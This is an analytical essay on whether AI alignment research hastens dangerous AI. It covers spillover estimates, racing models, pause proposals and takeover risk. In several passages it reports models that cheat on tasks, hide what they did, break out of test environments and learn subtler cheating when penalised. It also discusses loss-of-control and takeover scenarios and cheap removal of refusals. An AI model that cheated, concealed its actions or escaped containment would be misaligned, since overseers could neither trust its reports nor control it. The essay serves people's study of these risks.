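The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024) that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI sooner, a claim close to Nielsen's second premise. Once a company can get a model to do what people want, it almost immediately uses that ability in its products and its own programming tools. An obedient model can help someone write an unsafe one, a truthful model can answer that person's questions, and interpretability can help developers understand what they are building.

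Critch's "almost always" goes too far for safety work as a whole. Refusal training has made some models worse at reasoning, OpenAI's monitoring uses computing power that could have gone to research, and the company shelved a model because of its test results. Critch's claim is more convincing for methods that make a model more obedient or honest.

Critch doesn't share Nielsen's view that speed is generally bad, because if AI arrived later, after companies had built up a huge stock of chips, its abilities might jump more abruptly. He was also pleased that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because the public could see what was coming. He mainly argues that the effect of a technical result depends on who uses it and for what. In a comment on *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, one reader suggested that researchers could align AI with human flourishing instead of its users' wishes. Critch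 agreed with the aim, but answered that without a model of how people will use the results, nobody can check whether purely technical work will serve it.

*Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, an essay from Stephen Casper's website, likewise calls it a pervasive mistake to equate alignment with safety, and suggests that AI companies find the mistake convenient. Both essays give good reasons to ask who will use a method before developing it, but neither shows that those users will usually misuse it.

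### Whether an aligned system would refuse

The most direct reply to Nielsen is that a well-aligned system would not help a murderer. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) works out when this is true, treating alignment as agreement between a system's goals and those of some group. If the group is a single company, its members can use the system against everyone else, but a system aligned with everyone whose interests count morally would not ignore anyone's interests. The definition of alignment therefore doesn't imply that it raises the risk of misuse.

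Some argue that, in practice, alignment often makes AI systems easier to misuse. Without any alignment, people could hardly get a system to carry out a complicated plan, good or bad. Developers can also use the same methods to teach a model to refuse or to comply, and a little further training can cheaply undo the refusals. Anyone who can use a model can try a jailbreak, but retraining it requires more access, and changing its internal representations requires direct access to the model. Refusals therefore offer the least protection against a model's own developers, or against a government that can give those developers orders.

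A system much more capable than people might defend itself against misuse, if it had a firm goal of doing so. But people also want to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. Bad controllers can redirect a system that accepts every correction from its controllers, but good controllers may be unable to repair one that resists correction. Better alignment methods can't remove this conflict, because someone still has to decide whose corrections the system should accept.

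One reader of Nielsen's 2025 essay proposed giving AI a principle, such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. People have sometimes seen such dangers early. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and biologists recently abandoned work towards mirror bacteria, whose reversed molecules might let them escape immune defences. But scientists also miss dangers. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they thought one form of lithium would be inert. Szilard's foresight also didn't stop governments from building the bomb, and a principle built into one company's AI wouldn't bind its rivals.

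Bostrom offers a way to estimate how much imperfect refusals reduce risk. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from easily available weapons by only 5% to 10%. Nobody knows whether a disaster would take one such person or thousands, so he spreads the probability evenly over powers of ten. Halving the number lowers it by about 0.3 powers of ten, so his guess corresponds to uncertainty over three to six powers of ten.

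In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra let through about a fifth as many forbidden requests as GPT-5.6 Sol. If that also cut the number of successful attackers nearly fivefold, the risk would fall by 11% to 23% by the same arithmetic. The true figure is probably lower, because attackers can try many times or use a different model. Refusals are worth having, but they would have to become very reliable and very widespread to remove most of the risk.

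It is also uncertain how much danger models would pose if they never refused. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two early studies in which people with a language model did not plan a biological attack significantly better than people with only the internet. They also cite 2025 reports from Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that newer models give more help. Current models may still lack the laboratory skills an attacker needs, but a system that could do everything an expert team can would have them.

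### Whether aligned AI would strengthen defence

Aligned AI could also help people defend themselves. Nielsen describes proposals for wearable devices that detect a new pathogen and devise a countermeasure on the spot. He also notes that high-security laboratory space costs only a few times as much as property in San Francisco, so people might be able to make ordinary buildings much safer if they had to. AI could design these defenses quickly, but people would still have to pay for them and install them all over the world.

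Defence doesn't always lag behind attack. A software fix can reach many machines within days, whereas making buildings safe from a new pathogen would take years. Nielsen's pessimism is therefore more convincing for biology than for computer security.

Bostrom thinks a general solution would require far more effective policing and stronger global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI checking the recordings for suspicious activity. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Nobody could run such a system with AI that misreports what the recordings show, so alignment might be necessary for leaving the semi-anarchic condition. But the system would give its operators enormous power over everyone else. Nielsen wants surveillance with limits built into the technology, so that people need not trust the authorities.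 He says nobody yet knows how to do this in general.

He also concedes that people who work on governance and defence will have to rely more and more on AI. Misaligned AI would make their work less reliable too. Alignment therefore helps defenders as well as attackers, and which side gains more probably depends on the kind of attack.

### Losing control without a new weapon

People could lose control of AI even if it never discovered a dangerous technology. Suppose companies put AI into ordinary robots and let it run power stations, farms and water supplies. If these systems then acted together against people, they could cut off electricity, food and water.

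Nielsen treats loss of control as a special case of the vulnerable world hypothesis, with superintelligence itself as the dangerous technology. This case doesn't quite fit his version of the hypothesis, which is about cheap and simple recipes, because he acknowledges that the first superintelligence will probably be extremely expensive. He expects cheaper ones to follow, though.

How a risk is classified matters less than what would reduce it. Checking orders for synthetic DNA could prevent a biological attack, but it wouldn't protect against misaligned systems that already run the power grid, whereas alignment would. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think that laws and institutions have more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover, because a system capable of one would be too powerful for society to restrain. Alignment is therefore harder to replace as a protection against loss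 of control than against misuse.

Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, raises the possibility that the first superintelligence will dominate the world. Nobody could then build an unrestricted rival, so the fourth premise would fail, and almost everything would depend on whether that one system was aligned and with whom. Nielsen replies that companies would still supply plenty of alignment. He suspects that alignment work has so far brought such an outcome closer in time but made it less likely. However, he calls the issue very complicated and gives little evidence for either claim.

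### Alignment that buyers won't pay for

Nielsen's own account of markets provides the best argument against applying his advice to all alignment work. In 2026 he wrote that markets supply safety well when customers suffer the harm soon and can see its cause, as with plane crashes, but badly when the harm takes decades to appear or falls on other people, as with asbestos and air pollution.

Some alignment problems are more like asbestos. Customers complain when an assistant ignores them, but not when a system behaves well now and would behave badly with more power. The hidden faults that worried METR are of this kind. By Nielsen's test, companies will do too little work on such problems. He says nearly all alignment work at the leading companies also serves their business goals. Even if he is right, that covers only the work they have chosen to do, and they may have neglected other useful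 work.

Because customers don't pay for work on hidden faults, it would probably also speed up AI development less at first than work on visible faults. Later, it could shorten takeoff by letting companies check less of the research their AI systems do.

Partial success could be worse than either failure or full success. The talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* describes a "ditch of danger": nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but a somewhat better aligned one is so useful that companies deploy it before anyone can trust it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released despite its cheating, fits this description. If the talk is right, commercial alignment may lead companies to deploy systems that can't yet be trusted, and developers would need the neglected kind of alignment to make them trustworthy. More alignment would then raise the total risk at first and lower it later.

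### An example with two risks

The disagreement is easier to see with numbers, all of which are invented here. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI and a 10% chance that someone uses AI to cause mass harm. Alignment work halves the first risk to 10%. It also makes AI more useful and brings it sooner, which raises the second to 15%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

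1 − (1 − L)(1 − M)

where L is the chance of losing control and M is the chance of catastrophic misuse. The total falls from 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%, to 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%. If misuse rises to 20%, the total is 28% again and the gain vanishes. Above 20%, successful alignment makes the world more dangerous.

The result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Loss of control at first | Misuse at first | Total at first | Level of misuse that cancels the gain from halving loss of control |
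|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 28% | 20% |
| 5% | 30% | 33.5% | 31.8% |
| 20% | 2% | 21.6% | 12.9% |

Someone who thinks misuse is the main danger, as in the second row, should oppose alignment work that raises the risk of misuse by even two percentage points. In the third row, that risk would have to rise more than sixfold to cancel the benefit of alignment. So people could agree completely about the effects of alignment and still disagree about whether it is worthwhile.

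The risks may not be independent, since a race between companies could cause both. This doesn't change the answer in the first row, where loss of control falls from 20% to 10% and misuse rises from 10% to 20%, because the two risks have swapped values. The severity of each catastrophe matters more. Mass harm from misuse might leave most people alive, while a loss of control could be permanent. If loss of control is twice as bad as misuse, and we ignore the small chance of both, misuse could rise to 30% before it cancelled the gain from the lower risk of losing control.

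A fair comparison must also account for what companies would do anyway. Suppose their commercial work would raise the risk of misuse to 14% and cut the risk of loss of control to 12%, for a total of 24.3%. Additional alignment research that changed these to 15% and 10% would lower the total only slightly, to 23.5%. But if commercial work left loss of control at 20%, because customers never noticed the remaining faults, the additional research would reduce the total from 31.2% to 23.5%. Nielsen's argument is therefore weakest when applied to research on those hidden faults.

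Other measures could keep misuse from rising. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest reducing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release and making it clearer who is liable for harm. They expect most of these measures to lower one risk without raising the other. If the measures held the risk of misuse at 10% while alignment halved the chance of losing control, the total risk would fall to 19%.

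## Weighing earlier arrival against a lower risk of catastrophe

The example with two risks left out time. If alignment brings powerful AI sooner, people lose time to prepare for it, including time they would have spent on alignment. Several researchers have tried to calculate whether a lower risk of catastrophe is worth the earlier arrival. Catastrophe here means loss of human control over AI unless the text says otherwise.

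Discussions usually start from an idea that Bostrom proposed in 2002, now often called differential progress. It holds that people may be unable to stop a dangerous technology but can influence the order in which technologies arrive, so they should advance protective ones first. Researchers whose work helps both alignment and capability often defend it by saying that it helps alignment more than capability. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum distrusted this defence because most of the ways such work could help alignment lie in the future, so researchers can argue for whichever conclusion suits them.

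### Time that extra researchers can't replace

Soares thinks that research of this kind usually does more harm than good, even when it does help alignment more. In 2022 he explained why with a simplified model. Suppose that aligning an AI system as capable as people takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each. Four researchers could work on these at the same time, but adding more people would not get any of them done sooner.

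If such a system is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that brings it two years closer makes success impossible, even if the research also completes all 900 shareable person-years, because more money and people can't make up for the lost time.

The long pieces of work Soares had in mind were theoretical. He doubted that anyone could have produced general relativity without years of rethinking the basic concepts, and he thought a field sometimes has to train a whole generation on a flawed framework before someone can replace it. Observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among researchers. He thought that researchers who accept faster AI in return for more of that work are giving up time, which is scarce, to get more of something plentiful.

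The example makes a speed-up look worse than the model behind it implies. A two-year speed-up is fatal only if the system would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If the system is 40 years away, the speed-up does no harm, and if it is ten years away, the long pieces would not have been finished anyway. For someone who considers every arrival date in the next 50 years equally likely, a two-year speed-up lowers the chance of success by 4 percentage points, and a one-week speed-up lowers it by about 0.04 points. Most estimates of the speed-up from RLHF and interpretability are in days or weeks.

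The 25-year pieces also may not exist. Christiano objected that Soares gave no evidence that alignment research is more sequential than capability research. Other readers noted that engineering projects are easy to divide among people, and that practical know-how about alignment might be good enough for each new generation of models. A defender of Soares answered that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows even in principle how to do it.

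AI could shorten the long pieces of work. A system that thought 20 times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in 15 months. But people would have to trust it with open-ended conceptual work, the kind automated researchers have done worst at so far.

### Christiano's three factors

In early 2023 Christiano reached a very different conclusion by estimating three quantities:

- A is the number of people working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers. He used 1% to 10%.
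- B is how much they speed up capability by accident, compared with how much they would if they worked on it directly. He guessed 10%.
- C is how many times worse it is to bring capability forward by a month than it is good to bring safety research forward by a month. He used 10.

The harm from spillovers, as a share of the value of the safety work, is then

A × B × C

In one month, the safety field advances safety research by a month. If it has a tenth of all AI researchers, and each adds a tenth as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher would, the field also advances capabilities by a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours. If each of those hours counts ten times as much as an hour of safety progress, the harm is equivalent to losing a tenth of a month of safety research, or 10% of the benefit. If the field has only 1% of AI researchers, the harm is 1% of the benefit.

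Christiano's own estimate was close to 1%, because he thought research accounts for less than 30% of what brings powerful AI closer, with the rest coming from sources such as better chips, experience with products and training new people. He also thought that avoiding spillovers would greatly hinder safety research, because researchers who gave up 30% of their possible topics would crowd into the others and lose far more than they would from a 30% cut in output.

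He knew that many safety researchers would choose a much higher B. Some seemed to put it at 100% in general, and at ten times for the best alignment work:

| Value of B | Cost if A is 1% | Cost if A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 10 times | 100% | 1,000% |

If B is 100%, spillovers cancel the benefit of the work, and at 1,000% they do ten times as much harm as the work does good. Christiano considered B the most interesting disagreement. It is also hard to settle with an average, because a few findings probably cause most of the spillover. B may be close to zero for a typical paper and far above 100% for something like RLHF. The formula therefore works fairly well for the whole field but poorly for an unusual project.

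The dispute with Soares is mostly about C. Christiano assumes that a fixed amount of safety research can make up for each lost month of calendar time. In Soares's model, no amount of research is enough once the spare time runs out. Whichever view is right, Christiano added, people who call a safety project harmful often just think it doesn't make anything safer, in which case it would be a waste even if it had no effect on speed.

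### Conjecture's demand for stronger evidence

Christiano made this calculation in reply to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post from the AI company Conjecture. The post mainly criticised researchers who deliberately advance capability and say that this will help safety. But it also criticised Christiano's claim that RLHF mattered little because others would soon have developed it. Conjecture argued that if every alignment researcher reasons that way, their small contributions soon add up.

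Conjecture wanted overwhelming evidence for such work, not just plausible evidence. Capability research brings money and prestige, so people will find arguments for it more easily than arguments against it. A single group can also go ahead without anyone else's consent, so the most optimistic group decides for everyone. A critic with experience on two alignment teams replied that the pressure there was against capability work, since colleagues disapproved of it and many people felt uneasy about contributing to the danger. Both descriptions could be accurate for different workplaces.

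The post also argued that small gains compound. It showed two growth curves, one with a slight early rise that led to dangerous AI much sooner. Critics pointed out that the "slight" rise was a doubling. If capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 1% brings every later milestone forward by about five days, whether the gain comes now or in ten years.

The growth equation for AI research leads to a similar result. Whenever the speed of progress depends only on the current level of AI, a sudden gain saves exactly the time the field would have needed to make the same gain. In the accelerating example where the first doubling takes a year, a 1% gain saves about five days at the start and less than three days after ten doublings. So Conjecture was right that an early gain can matter more than a later one of the same size, but because early progress is slower, not because the gain compounds.

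Extra investment is an exception because it can keep speeding up research after the first gain, so the estimates for ChatGPT depended heavily on how long the excitement would last.

### Safety progress and the capability frontier

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith compares the capability frontier, which is the most capable AI anyone has built, with the range of capability that people can develop and use safely. Danger comes when the frontier moves outside that range. People can respond by extending the range (safety progress), finding out how close the frontier is to the edge of the range (risk evaluation), or holding the frontier back (capability restraint).

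Invented numbers can illustrate how capability spillovers from alignment work affect the time left. Suppose the edge of the safe range is 4 points ahead of the frontier. The frontier advances 10 points a year and the edge 8, so the frontier overtakes the edge in two years. If an alignment advance adds 2 points a year to safety and 1 to capability, the frontier gains only 1 point a year on the edge and overtakes it in four years. If the advance adds 1 point a year to each, the frontier still overtakes the edge in two years. If it adds more to capability than to safety, this happens sooner.

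In this example, an advance that helps alignment twice as much as capability is clearly good, because the example measures both in the same units and counts progress on any part of alignment. Soares would reject many such advances because he thinks the slowest part of alignment decides the outcome. If he is right, the edge of the safe range hardly moves until someone finishes the long theoretical pieces, however many points other work seems to add.

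Carlsmith also argues that time is more valuable at some levels of capability than at others. He hopes for a period in which AI systems can help greatly with safety research but cannot yet overpower people. A year of restraint during that period could extend the safe range much more than a year before it. On this view, an alignment method does little harm by bringing the period closer but could do a great deal of harm by shortening it.

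### Races between developers

The calculations so far treat AI development as a single process, but companies and countries compete. *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can give up safety to gain speed. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e, for enmity, measures how much the team minds losing.

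Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It will do so if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which is what it can expect if it lets the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore choose at most

s = Δ / e

or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the AI is safe only 20% of the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, it is safe 40% of the time. The paper finds that extra teams and extra enmity both increase the danger. Knowing more about everyone's capabilities can also increase it, because teams that know the race is close cut more corners.

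If alignment research halves the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety, the same reasoning gives a safety level of 2Δ/e, so the leader can be twice as safe in this model. This extension isn't in the paper. It assumes that capability is fixed, so teams can use the speed they save only to increase safety.

The political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues found that when competing developers can also choose how much performance to aim for, safer technology can lead them to take more risk, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. If extra performance brings a large enough reward, the added risk can cancel the benefit of the safety research.

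### Gan's model of the takeoff

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a similar response with numbers for today's industry. Gan assumes that three laboratories each use 50% of their computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. In the model, the takeoff begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, it lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, with three-quarters of the danger in the last three months.

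These are illustrative inputs, several of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. Gan then asks what would happen if the laboratories used less of their computing power for research:

| Situation | Share of computing used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
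| One slows almost completely and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | Differs between laboratories | 57% |
| A common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

To explain why laboratories race, Gan compares how much safer a month of delay must make the world before they accept it. He measures danger by cumulative hazard H, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Under a common rule, a further month is worthwhile if it lowers H by at least r, the rate at which the companies discount later profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A racing laboratory demands a reduction of

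N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With Gan's values this is 8.3% a month, 33 times as much. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own research adds, and each gains customers from its rivals by arriving early.

Gan set the racing speed by choosing κ so that the model's laboratories would use 50% of their computing for research, rather than deriving it from data. The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

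In the model, slowing down helps only because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of that research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and neither the racing laboratories nor a common rule would slow development. The case for delay and the case for alignment research therefore depend on each other in the model.

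It also estimates how better safety research would affect both speed and risk. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories would respond by raising the research share from 50% to 61%, which would shorten the takeoff by about a month, and the chance would fall only to 66%. If safety research became twice as productive, they would stop serving customers and finish in less than 15 months, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall to 44%. Alignment research therefore brings the end of the takeoff closer and makes the takeoff safer, because the faster race cancels only about a quarter to a third of the reduction in risk.

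Gan assumes that safety research doesn't directly help capability research. If it did, the takeoff would be even shorter. A racing laboratory that saves one month adds about 0.083 to cumulative hazard, so this direct help would have to save another three or four months to cancel the benefit of the 25% improvement. The highest estimate of how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release is 16 weeks, which is about that long, but the model counts danger only during the takeoff, not before it.

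One result bears on whether to publish spillovers. In the model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real companies would keep some findings to themselves and that foreign rivals would read the rest. The result suggests that secrecy can also speed up a race, but it gives no reason to expect that publishing one more interpretability paper would slow one.

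### The case for speed

Gan's common rule would leave a great deal of computing power unused for research, because chips keep accumulating for 69 months while research gets 0.06% of them. By the model's equation, a laboratory that broke the rule and returned to 50% would immediately do research about 29 times as fast. Researchers call such unused potential an overhang, and it is one of the main arguments against slowing down.

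Christiano has put numbers on a version of this argument. Making AI look a year more advanced today might bring powerful AI closer by only half a year, because building chips and training people take time whatever current models can do. People would lose a year now but get half a year back later. They would break even if later years were twice as valuable for safety as present ones, and gain the equivalent of half a present year if later years were three times as valuable. He thought most of the safety community's work was less than a tenth as valuable as work done close to the danger would be.

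In 2023, Christiano guessed that faster progress had helped until about the time of GPT-3 and had probably done harm since. A commenter from the research group AI Impacts offered some evidence against his half-year estimate of the later slowdown. In the group's preliminary data on AI and other technologies, progress did not seem to slow after a large advance. The dataset was small and the group had done no rigorous statistics, so this is only a weak reason to doubt Christiano's figure.

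Another argument for speed is that researchers learn more from real systems than from theory. This argument was stronger when the available systems were too weak to show the problems that worried people. The models of 2026 already cheat, hide what they have done and break out of test environments, so a pause would leave researchers with plenty to study. Some problems may still appear only in more capable systems, but researchers can't safely study those systems unless they can contain them.

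Delay also costs lives if advanced AI could cure diseases. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might live another 1,400. The gamble then increases their life expectancy as long as the chance of death is below

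1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Comparing building it now with building it later gives a much lower number. About 60 million people die each year, which is roughly 0.06% of the population each month. If these deaths were the only downside of waiting, waiting another month would be worthwhile in Gan's model whenever it lowered cumulative hazard by more than 0.06%. That is less than the 0.25% threshold in his common rule, so someone who cared only about deaths would want to take even longer than 69 months.

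Bostrom also counts better health and people's preference for earlier benefits, both of which make waiting worse. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pausing briefly before full use. This fits Christiano and Carlsmith's view that extra time is most valuable late in development.

The answer also depends on whether future generations count. Bostrom's work supports haste if they don't, but in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he argued that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

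### Replies from opponents of racing

Some people want to build advanced AI quickly because a less careful company or country might otherwise build it first. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond to this argument as it applies to countries. They argue that a race would make catastrophe more likely, partly by leaving too little time for safety research and partly by raising the risk of nuclear conflict. They also doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else. A country that agreed to limits with its rivals could get most of the benefits of AI at much lower risk.

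Their argument depends on whether the countries could check that everyone kept such an agreement. Gan describes recent work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold back. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities can be dangerous in a race, but a country without that knowledge has little reason to trust an agreement to end the race.

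The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, goes further. It expects that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so it wants governments to agree on an international halt. If its prediction is right, the overhang matters little, since a gradual approach to a system nobody can align would end as badly as a sudden one. MIRI hopes a halt would last long enough for people, perhaps with intelligence enhanced by biotechnology, to find a different approach, because it doesn't expect today's alignment methods to succeed even with a few more years of work.

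A halt of that length would need very strong enforcement, because chips and algorithms would keep improving unless governments restricted those too. If MIRI is wrong, the halt would also be very harmful by Bostrom's standard. But the benefits of AI do not justify speed if the AI kills everyone before they arrive, so the dispute is mainly about how likely alignment is to work.

### Christiano's lectures of November 2026

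Christiano was more worried in 2026 than in his replies to Soares and Conjecture. *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (AI Safety Foundation, 2026) lists the three public lectures he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, on alignment, self-improving AI and governance. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke only for himself. In the version of the lectures that he and Wiblin published, he says that if AI is built as fast and as easily as possible, the chance of an AI takeover is something like a coin flip. He hopes the real figure is much lower, and stresses that any such number is a personal judgement.

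According to Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the chance of losing control in that year at well over 10% if developers don't take precautions that would slow them significantly.

Part of his reason was a burst of progress in mathematics. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argues that AI brought more advances in October than mathematicians had made in the previous decade, and asks what would happen if machine learning progressed in the same way. He admits that machine learning is messier and that its experiments need more computing power. Another reason was METR's report that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.

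According to Zvi's summary, his main proposal is to pause progress in the algorithms behind leading models until security and alignment are ready for further progress. He wants to begin now because slowing down later would be harder. A company that stopped after building a dangerous model could have it stolen, and would then face a rival with the same model and less interest in safety. The time would therefore be used first to protect models from theft and to build institutions that can tell when to stop.

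Christiano expects less from current alignment methods. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he says RLHF "will probably break down at some point". His Alignment Research Center is working on a theoretical alternative in case today's methods fail, but he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%. If he is right, a short pause spent only on alignment research might achieve little, whereas a few months could greatly improve security.

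Zvi agrees with much of this but lists several ways the takeover might not happen. For instance, an AI that seized control of its own test might collect its reward and pursue no further goal. Nobody knows how often training produces systems with wider goals, which makes Christiano's estimate uncertain.

### Other proposals to slow down, and those who reject them

Several people inside the industry and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter had already called for a slower pace. In September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei has long hoped that extra time would let interpretability catch up with capability, and in 2025 he wanted interpretability to be able to detect most problems in a model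 by 2027.

OpenAI's Pachocki wants alignment and monitoring to become good enough to justify scaling at full speed. So the two leaders expect much more from current research than MIRI does, and they want a slower race rather than an indefinite halt. The pauses of 2026 were far shorter than any delay in Gan's model, where it takes a year to lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

Stephen Casper also wants to slow AI down but, unusually, would prefer less alignment research. Shapira reports that Casper worries less about extinction than about a few companies having extremely powerful AI, and that he favours taxes and regulation. He would use the time gained to strengthen public control of the companies. More obedient models could make that harder, because they would primarily obey the companies that own them.

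The proposals for a slower pace met open opposition. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such an agreement doesn't slow the race. Even if it led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories would put the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to about 4%.

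Companies that don't slow down can also answer Gan that a pledge binding only one of them gives its rivals a lead. In the model, one laboratory that slows almost completely achieves only 27% of what the common rule would. Amodei made commercial leadership part of his argument for coordination, and the companies kept competing while they discussed it. A week after Christiano's lectures, Zvi's *AI #195* listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Unless governments or the companies agree on a common limit, competition will determine how much time alignment researchers have.
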